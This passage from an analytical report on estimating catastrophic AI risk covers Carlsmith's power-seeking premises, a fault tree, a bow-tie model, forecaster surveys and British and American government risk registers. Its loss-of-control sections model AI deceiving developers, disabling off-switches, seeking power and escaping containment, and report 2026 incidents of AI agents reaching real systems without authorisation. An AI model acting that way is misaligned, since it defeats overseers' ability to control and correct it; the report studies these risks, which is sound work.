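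The drawback of Bayesian networks is that someone has to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Berkeley's paper works through phishing as a case study but proposes no definitive threshold. It describes a method for making one kind of decision, whereas SaferAI has already produced estimates that people can dispute.

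### Biology has an experiment

Biologists can test part of a risk model in a laboratory. Righetti and Halstead, who wrote the worm study, have also estimated how much AI might add to the risk of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti and Halstead start with a hypothetical test result, such as AI enabling an extra ten in every 100 science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much more likely such an epidemic would become.

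This test is closer to the harm than a hacking puzzle is, because it measures what people can do with AI's help. But the significance of ten extra successes per 100 people depends on how many could succeed unaided. If five could, AI would triple the number of capable people, whereas if 50 could, it would add only a fifth. The modeller also has to estimate how many capable people would want to cause an epidemic, which no laboratory can measure.

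A laboratory trial published in February 2026 tested AI's effect on 153 people. Its interval for the uplift includes zero, so AI may have made no difference. Entering zero in the risk model on that basis would be a mistake, because a trial of this size could easily miss the ten-percentage-point effect that Righetti and Halstead consider. If the trial had two equal groups and half the people without AI succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points either way. A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

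The proper input is the whole interval, including the possibilities that AI had no effect and that it helped a good deal. A trial also measures only the AI models that existed at the time. SaferAI's method can extrapolate to stronger ones, but only by relying on judgement.

Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But fifty years without an epidemic of this kind would rule out only rates above about 6% a year, at 95% confidence, and a record from before capable AI can't put a bound on the risk that AI adds.

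### What AI developers publish

Few developers publish anything comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety policies of 12 companies, using criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or the steps that lead to harm. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling and xAI scored 31%, while the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. None of the 12 gives its scenarios a probability or a severity score.

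xAI describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which the graders consider the only actual risk model in any of the policies. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes with a scenario for each. Nvidia has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently doesn't apply it to scenarios. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without saying how large a chance of it would be acceptable.

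The graders work for SaferAI, so they were judging companies partly on whether those companies follow SaferAI's recommendations. They also helped write the policy of G42, one of the 12 companies graded. But they publish the quotations behind each score, and anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

Companies may do more in private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that several firms have built threat modelling for AI and cyberattacks into their risk management. Stelling and colleagues assessed only published policies, and for Anthropic they graded the version before its February 2026 rewrite. The published policies still give outsiders no figures showing whether a developer considers cyberattacks or biological weapons the larger risk.

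## Loss of control over AI: estimating an event without precedent

SaferAI could start its cyber estimates from attacks that criminals already carry out, but modellers have no such starting point for loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. This has never happened on a large scale, so there is no yearly frequency to adjust and there are no past losses to scale up. Researchers have instead broken the event into parts and judged each one separately. Three such attempts, from 2016, 2021 and 2026, divide it very differently, and they don't all estimate the same event.

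### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, the diagram with which reactor engineers trace an accident back to its causes. The event at the top is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI system significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. They assume that it would arise through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one still. Six conditions must all hold:

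- superintelligence is possible by this route
- people build the first self-improving system
- containment fails, and the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity
- people fail to give it safe goals
- it does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from causing harm

An "and" gate joins the six events, so preventing any one would prevent the catastrophe. Many of the branches below them are alternatives. For example, developers could build the first system from a new design or by copying a human brain into software. An attempt to give it safe goals could fail because the theory was wrong, the code was faulty or a rival interfered.

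Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because doing so rigorously would take much more research. In two places they don't know whether to draw an AND gate or an OR gate. One concerns the safety measures that developers might build in before launch: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the system improves, openness to further training, and anything else that might help. If any one measure is enough, this defence fails only when all of them fail (an AND gate), but if every measure is necessary, a single failure defeats it (an OR gate). If there were four measures, each with an independent 50% chance of failing, the defence would fail about 6% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second.

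Better estimates for the individual measures would therefore be of little use until somebody works out how the measures combine. Barrett and Baum call this a key uncertainty, so their risk model identifies a research priority even though it contains no probabilities. The model also shows which steps a safeguard might affect. For instance, review boards could stop dangerous projects before anyone builds the first system, while enhancing human abilities would help mainly if the AI improved slowly. But the model cannot show which safeguard would reduce the risk most per dollar.

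### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. The report defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

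| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final total if this figure is 10 points lower | Final total if it is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
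| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The whole calculation is:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = about 0.05

No single change in the table moves the total by more than 1.3 percentage points. The third and fifth premises matter most, because ten points is a larger share of 40% than of 65% or 80%. But if all six figures change in the same direction, the total ranges from 1.6% to 12.7%. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high estimates, he got about 1% and about 40%. He also said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

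In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, but small changes to them would be enough to produce the increase. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the overall estimate, and it would be hard to show that either 40% or 46% was wrong.

### The bow-tie model of June 2026

Safety engineers use a bow-tie diagram to show an accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. A preprint from June 2026 puts loss of control over advanced AI in the middle, with six threats on one side and six consequences on the other. For each threat, it takes the probability that the threat arises by 2070 and multiplies it by the probability that every barrier fails. It then adds the six results.

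| Threat | Probability that it arises | Probability that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI that deceives its developers | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Goals that people can no longer correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Disabled off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Weaponisation by people | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
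| Total | | | 12.4% |

A Monte Carlo simulation with a range around each central value gives a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is far too narrow because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so high draws for some cancel low draws for others. But one mistaken assumption, such as how hard it is to control an AI system's goals, could push many inputs in the same direction. In the preprint, setting just the six threat probabilities to the bottom or top of their ranges moves the average result to about 8% or 18%. Setting every input to its lowest or highest value gives about 4% or 30%.

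The inputs come from earlier writing about AI risk, including Carlsmith's report. The preprint's appendix often notes that a source gives no direct figure and that the number is inferred. The result is close to those of some expert surveys, but this is weak confirmation because the model already drew on expert opinion.

The 12.8% also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%. In the preprint, loss of control leads to human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction only if three further barriers all fail, and the probability of that is about 23%. The overall probability of that outcome is therefore about 2.9%, which is the closest equivalent to Carlsmith's figure. Barrett and Baum's top event also differs, because they assume for their analysis that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe.

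The preprint's severity formula multiplies severity by the probability of losing control. Yet the preprint presents the result, 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, as the expected severity if control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. With the central inputs, the score is about 14 before multiplying by that probability and 1.8 after, so it is low mainly because loss of control is unlikely in the model. (The score can exceed 10 because the formula adds up consequences that could happen together.) A government that read the score as the damage to expect once control was lost would rank the risk much too low.

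### Why the totals can be too low or too high

Carlsmith's multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. To judge the fifth premise, they have to imagine that AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage even though companies and governments had strong reasons to prevent it. Someone who took that world seriously might give the fifth premise 60% instead of 40%, which would raise the overall probability to 7.7%.

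Carlsmith points out that people are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so every extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

A chain of "and" conditions also leaves out catastrophes that take another route. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises, but he excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate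 risks and maps a path to each, but assigns no probabilities. Chin notes that leading developers typically test for capabilities related to the sudden kind. Barrett and Baum's tree would miss a slow handover of decisions to AI systems that never improved themselves.

Adding up the probabilities of alternative routes can cause the opposite error and make the total too high. The June 2026 model assumes that its six threats almost never occur together. If they were independent, correcting for the overlap would lower the total only from 12.4% to 11.8%. But a single AI system could deceive its developers, gather resources, resist correction and disable its off-switch. If those four threats are one scenario, the model has counted it four times, and keeping only the largest of the four lowers the total to 6.8%.

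Another problem is that the same model treats the barriers as independent, which may make its estimate too low. The three barriers against deception are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and aligning its goals with people's. An AI system that could fool its monitors might have fooled its trainers too. If the barriers fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow, deception alone contributes 9% instead of 2.7%. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from double counting.

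One reviewer of Carlsmith's report put the risk above 77%. The reviewer thought that survival requires a long list of things to go right, not that catastrophe requires a long list of things to go wrong. This framing has the opposite bias, toward high estimates. If safety depends on six things going right, and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones did, the chance that at least one fails is 47%.

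Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and gets a much lower figure, about 1.6%. He thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. He argues that averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. An average can be far from the most likely value. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 21%, the average is 5%. But a government that has to decide today should still use the 5%, because it doesn't know which case it is in. The spread is more useful for deciding how much to pay for research that could show which case is true.

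### Forecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has compared AI experts with superforecasters. In late 2022 it ran a tournament that lasted for months and paid participants for persuading each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report its results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

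| | Lowest quarter of answers ends at | Median | Highest quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and few people changed their minds. Experts also disagreed widely with each other, so a government could not settle the question by deciding which group to trust.

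In a later study, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) appears to cite the same study but gives 25% and 0.1%, a ratio of 250. Both ratios exaggerate the typical disagreement, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. Hickman (2024), who previously worked at the institute, writes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that much of the dispute came from fundamental differences in worldview.

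Superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument also gave much lower figures than he did. They put the last three premises at 25%, 5% and 40%, and the chance that all six were true at 1%. But those three figures multiply to 0.5%, so the total could be no higher than that even if the first three premises were certain. The group's estimate therefore depends on whether the organisers ask about the parts or the whole. The forecasters may each have been consistent, because a group's typical answers to separate questions needn't multiply to its typical answer for the total.

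These differences matter for setting priorities. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points on the concerned group's estimate and by 0.012 points on the sceptics'. A government might reasonably accept a large cost for the first reduction but not for the second.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate and argue that none works. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but AI-caused extinction has no similar cases. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones, but no comparable theory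 covers future technology and how people will govern it. The third way is personal judgement, but forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

A forecaster's good record on other questions would not show whether to trust their estimate of this risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet Narayanan and Kapoor would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting.

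Their objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens companies and users, and it owes them a reason they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a guess qualifies. They prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus when she replied to them, argues that they can't avoid estimates either. They claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Aryeh Englander similarly commented on their essay that if the risk is so uncertain, governments should also check that their policies would work if it turned out to be high. This is the best reply to the critique, because a government that declines to act is also relying on a judgement about the risk, even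 if it never writes it down.

Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose inconsistencies that words like "negligible" would hide. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. She suggests that the sceptic might raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But the two starting figures allow a rise to one in 10,000 at most (one in a million divided by 1%). A sceptic who would go to one in a thousand must therefore have started with too low a figure for the catastrophe or too high a figure for the attack.

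Her evidence that forecasts work is less persuasive. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Invasions have many precedents, and this forecast could be checked within weeks, so it is little evidence that the same people can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe decades ahead.

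Hickman shows that probabilities are useful for reasoning, but she doesn't show that any of the published totals is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's critique therefore still counts against using a total such as 5% to rank loss of control above or below another danger. It applies less to using the component probabilities to find out where people disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

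Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Two experts might both put the probability at 25%. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with a weight of 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. The other might have almost none, with weights of 0.001 and 0.003 and the remaining 0.996 representing ignorance. Research is far more likely to change the second expert's estimate. Knowing this helps a government decide what to study, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on safeguards now, because an expert with almost no evidence can only call the catastrophe plausible.

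### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents under test had reached real computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are the closest thing yet to operating data for a model of loss of control. They show that agents can act outside the limits set for them and the barriers around a test can fail.

Known escapes by AI agents are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Three escapes in ten comparable tests would suggest a rate of 30%, while three in 10,000 would suggest 0.03%, so a modeller also needs to know how many agents could have escaped but did not. A barrier that failed because someone set it up wrongly also reveals little about how well a correctly built one would contain a much more capable system.

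Raising the probability that containment fails from 60% to 100% increases the June 2026 estimate only from 12.4% to 13.5%, because containment is a barrier against just one of the six threats in the model. In Carlsmith's argument, the incidents are relevant mainly to the first premise, about what AI systems can do, and the third, about how hard it is to build ones that don't seek power. But an agent may break into a computer just to finish its task, without seeking lasting power. The fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times Carlsmith's figure for the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and these incidents caused far less.

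How far evidence should change the overall probability of catastrophe depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Someone who started at 5% and thought the evidence twice as likely in the first case should move to 9.5%, while someone who thought it equally likely in both should stay at 5%. No record of past catastrophes can show which of them is right. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

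Carlsmith expected a good number of such "warning shots", whether or not a trillion-dollar failure followed. He thought they could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, but that these corrections could fail if AI improved too fast, safer systems were more expensive than their rivals, or dangerous systems behaved well until they had more to gain by misbehaving. What happens after the incidents may therefore be more informative than the incidents. For example, if agents kept escaping after developers had repaired the known faults, that would be stronger evidence for the third premise than the first escapes were.

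## Government assessments that compare AI with other catastrophes

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so governments have no agreed figure for comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war. The United States and Britain have still each published an assessment that includes AI. The American assessment gives no probability for AI, and the British one uses a different method for AI than for floods and epidemics.

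### RAND's six hazards

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk (GovInfo). They turned to RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published research on six hazards that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. The Department of Homeland Security released the report around the end of October 2024, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024).

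| Hazard | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Evidence for the likelihood | Evidence for the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 30 m across: once in 100 years; 300 m: once in 100,000; 3 km: once in 10 million | Geological record of impacts; observations of nearby objects | Good for immediate physical damage, weak for effects on society |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Dated rock deposits; sulphur in ice cores | Smaller eruptions and climate models |
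| Nuclear war | This century: from negligible to more than 80% | Judgements about human decisions | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | Warming above 4 °C: less than 1% | Observations and forecasts, less certain for later decades | Observed ecological change; tipping points uncertain |
| Pandemic | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases | Past pandemics |
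| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The asteroid figures have the firmest basis, because astronomers can track objects and calculate their orbits. At these rates, the chance of a 300-metre asteroid hitting Earth in a given century is about 0.1%, and the chance of a 3-kilometre one hitting is about 0.001%.

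Volcanologists have a patchier record. They have identified 47 supereruptions, the latest about 26,000 years ago, but the traces of others have eroded or been buried. Estimates from the rocks range from one supereruption every 714,000 years to one every 17,000, mainly because researchers correct for the missing eruptions in different ways. One team instead looked for sulphur layers found in the ice of both Greenland and Antarctica. It found three supereruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, two of which nobody has identified in the rocks, and calculated a rate of one every 14,300 years. Because the team had only three eruptions to count, chance alone could have made its estimate five times the true rate or just over a third of it.

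Still, these records are good enough to rank some events by frequency. Even on the lowest volcanic estimate, supereruptions would be 14 times as common as 3-kilometre impacts.

The death toll of a catastrophe may be hard to estimate even when there is a good record of how often it happens. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people in the longer term, mostly through loss of food, but they have low confidence in this range. They found little peer-reviewed work on the subject, and most of the available numbers were speculation or rules of thumb. With nuclear war, experts know a great deal about what a warhead does but very little about whether anyone will launch one, while for AI, estimates of both likelihood and harm are weak.

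### What RAND did and did not say about AI

Willis and colleagues describe AI mainly as making other catastrophes more likely. People could use it to cause harm, or AI systems could fail in ways that are hard to avoid, detect and correct. Their examples include AI that helps someone start a pandemic and military overreliance on AI that leads to nuclear war. They add that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or take decision-making away from people. The report's summary of findings gives no probability, death toll or cost for any of these outcomes.

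The researchers give two reasons for not making probabilities central to the report. First, evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and they think that even structured expert elicitation would probably be inadequate for new or poorly understood ones. Second, the six hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by a single number would lose more information than it conveyed. The researchers instead ask the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what it would damage, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is.

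This avoids false precision and shows planners where they could intervene, but it doesn't help them decide whether to spend the next million dollars on AI or pandemics. The report does compare the hazards by quality of evidence and how much of the world they would affect, but weak evidence about a hazard does not by itself make studying it worth the cost.

Treating AI as an amplifier also makes the six hazards overlap. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic in some period is 10% without AI and 12% with it. The extra two percentage points are both AI risk and pandemic risk. Counting them twice would exaggerate the total, while counting them only as pandemic risk would hide AI's contribution. The split also affects the choice of safeguard, because a safeguard on AI can remove at most those two points, whereas better vaccines would reduce the harm from any pandemic.

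The report is inconsistent about how AI risk will change over the next decade. A table of trends marks the risk as "increasing", but according to the text, the uncertainties make it difficult to determine any change with confidence. A briefing that used only the table would overstate the researchers' confidence.

Willis and colleagues also explain why people who agreed on the probabilities could still disagree about priorities. Some utilitarians count everyone who might ever live, perhaps another 80 trillion people on one set of assumptions. By that reasoning, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected 80,000 lives, although nobody could measure a change that small. Critics reply that this sacrifices living people to hypothetical ones, and some argue that talk of AI catastrophe diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as invasions of privacy.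 RAND tried to write an assessment that both sides could use, which is another reason the assessment doesn't add everything up.

Its five recommendations apply to all the hazards:

- use comprehensive risk assessments in managing these risks
- fund a coordinated research programme to reduce the uncertainty and improve the tools for managing the risks
- write plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate
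- expand international cooperation
- adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve

For AI, where the evidence is thinnest, these point to research before detailed plans. The report separately lists possible safeguards for AI, without ranking them. They include pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, and retaining the ability to roll them back.

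The catalogue marks response and recovery after an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. This is too pessimistic, because if AI's main effect is to make pandemics and wars more likely, many of the consequences are familiar, and the catalogue already lists responses to them, such as faster development of medicines and stockpiles of food.

### Britain's worst-case scenarios

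The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It is written mainly for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. The register contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. In the river flood, a large urban area is under water for two weeks and loses essential services for several more. The Cabinet Office said of the 2023 edition's scenarios that they were not predictions. Officials then score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact:

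| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, the 2023 edition defined a minor event as one that caused one to eight deaths or millions of pounds of damage, and a catastrophic event as one that caused more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. An accident that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed a million would therefore both score 5. All the global disasters that RAND studied would also score 5 if they reached Britain at full strength, so the scale could not rank them by severity.

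The likelihood scores aren't fully comparable either. Officials estimate the chance of a deliberate attack over two years and of other events over five, because malicious threats change faster. A 10% chance is about 5.1% a year when spread over two years, but about 2.1% a year over five. A cyberattack could therefore be about two and a half times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same score.

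A future pandemic and a water supply failure score highest overall, with catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, as BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) also notes. A national power cut would also be catastrophic but has a low likelihood.

### Where AI appears in the register

The register covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a "chronic" risk, which does its damage gradually over many years. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks and uses a different method from the register, so AI as a whole has no likelihood or impact score that can be compared with the pandemic's.

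AI also affects some of the acute risks. According to the guide, it can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. Each time officials update the register, those responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI interact with it. This resembles RAND's treatment of AI as an amplifier, and it avoids counting the same harm twice. But the scores don't show how much of a cyberattack's likelihood comes from AI, so a reader can't tell how much making AI safer would reduce it.

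A loss of control over AI could be sudden, which makes it a poor fit for the list of chronic risks. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government that AI was already a chronic risk and that the science and technology department kept a separate AI risk register, which covered loss of control. He did not promise to add the scenarios to the national register. Defence Online (2026) reports that the July edition added seven risks, none of which is a loss of control over AI: a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a digital resilience failure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

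### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

The register plots its acute risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Many organisations colour the boxes to show priority. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local version for emergency planners, uses the national likelihood bands and four colours for ratings from "low" to "critical".

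In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that national and international standards had encouraged the use of risk matrices, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He then proved that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The example below uses the British likelihood bands and invented loss bands, in which "significant" means £1 billion to £10 billion and "catastrophic" means more than £10 billion.

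| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood score | Impact score | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | £1.2 billion | £72 million | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 4% | £9 billion | £360 million | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 0.1% | £1 trillion | £1 billion | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A has the same impact score as B and a higher likelihood score, yet its expected loss is only a fifth as large. Recolouring the boxes wouldn't fix this error, because no sensible scheme would rate A's box below B's. An organisation that multiplies the two scores, as many do, would rank all three risks in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses.

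The two boxes overlap in expected loss. A's box covers £50 million (5% of £1 billion) to £2.5 billion (25% of £10 billion), and B's covers £10 million to £500 million. If a risk in each box has an expected loss between £50 million and £500 million, either one could be the larger. Narrower bands would reduce the overlap but couldn't remove it. Risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, since halving the likelihood offsets doubling the loss. Because the boxes have straight sides, the curve cuts through some of them, leaving risks with larger and smaller expected losses in the same box. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains in more detail when the two kinds of ranking agree.

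Cox found that matrices do worst when rare events are also the most severe, which is the pattern people fear from AI. Risk C shows why, since its loss is more than 100 times B's but its impact score is only one point higher. Like the scores in the Sybil cyber scenario, these scores are only rankings, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which builds on Cox's work, notes that people recommend matrices especially when they have little or no data. That makes matrices tempting for rare, severe AI risks, where data are scarce and matrices do worst.

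Leaving out extreme scenarios can also understate the expected loss. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of costing £5 billion and a 0.1% chance of costing £1 trillion. A planner who considers only the first scenario calculates an expected loss of £500 million and misses another £1 billion from the second.

Cox's proof shows that these errors are possible, but it doesn't establish that the British register contains them. Outsiders can't check, because the register gives a band such as 5–25% and not the estimate behind it. Some comparisons are still reliable. For example, a risk that scores 4 on both scales has a larger expected loss than one that scores 1 on both, wherever each falls within its bands.

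### Is an exact order necessary?

Emergency planners often don't need a precise estimate of likelihood. A hospital preparing for a pandemic has to know how many patients and absent staff to expect, which it can estimate from the scenario's figure that half the population could fall ill. Its staffing plan would change little whether the likelihood was 6% or 20%. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, also write their own risk registers, so a coastal county can give more weight to storm surges than an inland one.

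Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a risk matrix is useful in a workshop because it gets people talking and gives them a consistent way to set priorities. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. The UK Health Security Agency is similarly modest about its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which draws on the national method. It says the findings are not prescriptive or tied to any specific policy.

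The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of power or a surge of patients. A backup generator helps whether a storm, a faulty update or an AI-assisted attack cuts off the electricity. This approach is sensible when nobody knows how probable a cause is. It is less useful against a gradual loss of human control over decisions, because no generator or stockpile would restore that control. Prevention would matter far more than emergency response in that case.

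This defence is sound for planning, but the guide also says that standard scales let readers "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". Cox's proof shows that the scales can't guarantee this for risks in neighbouring boxes. A minister also can't divide a prevention budget using the matrix alone, because it leaves out the effect of each safeguard.

### Decisions on AI

Neither RAND's recommendations nor the British guide identifies a spending or policy decision on AI that resulted from the assessments, though officials may have used the assessments without saying so. The American law requires FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans and then test it in a national exercise. RAND expected its analysis to inform that work, but a general emergency strategy could satisfy the law without changing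 how the government regulates AI or what it spends on AI safety.

The British government announced the new register alongside a campaign to help the public prepare for emergencies. It also considers AI outside that register, in the science department's register and in five scenarios officials have written for AI in 2030, which range from a "slow burn" to a take-off. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes the scenarios as a shared baseline for long-term planning across departments. Departments can use them to check whether a policy would work in all five futures, without first agreeing on which is most likely.

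## A survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The Delphi method is a form of structured expert elicitation, which RAND doubted could produce useful probabilities for new or poorly understood hazards.

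### Finding the experts

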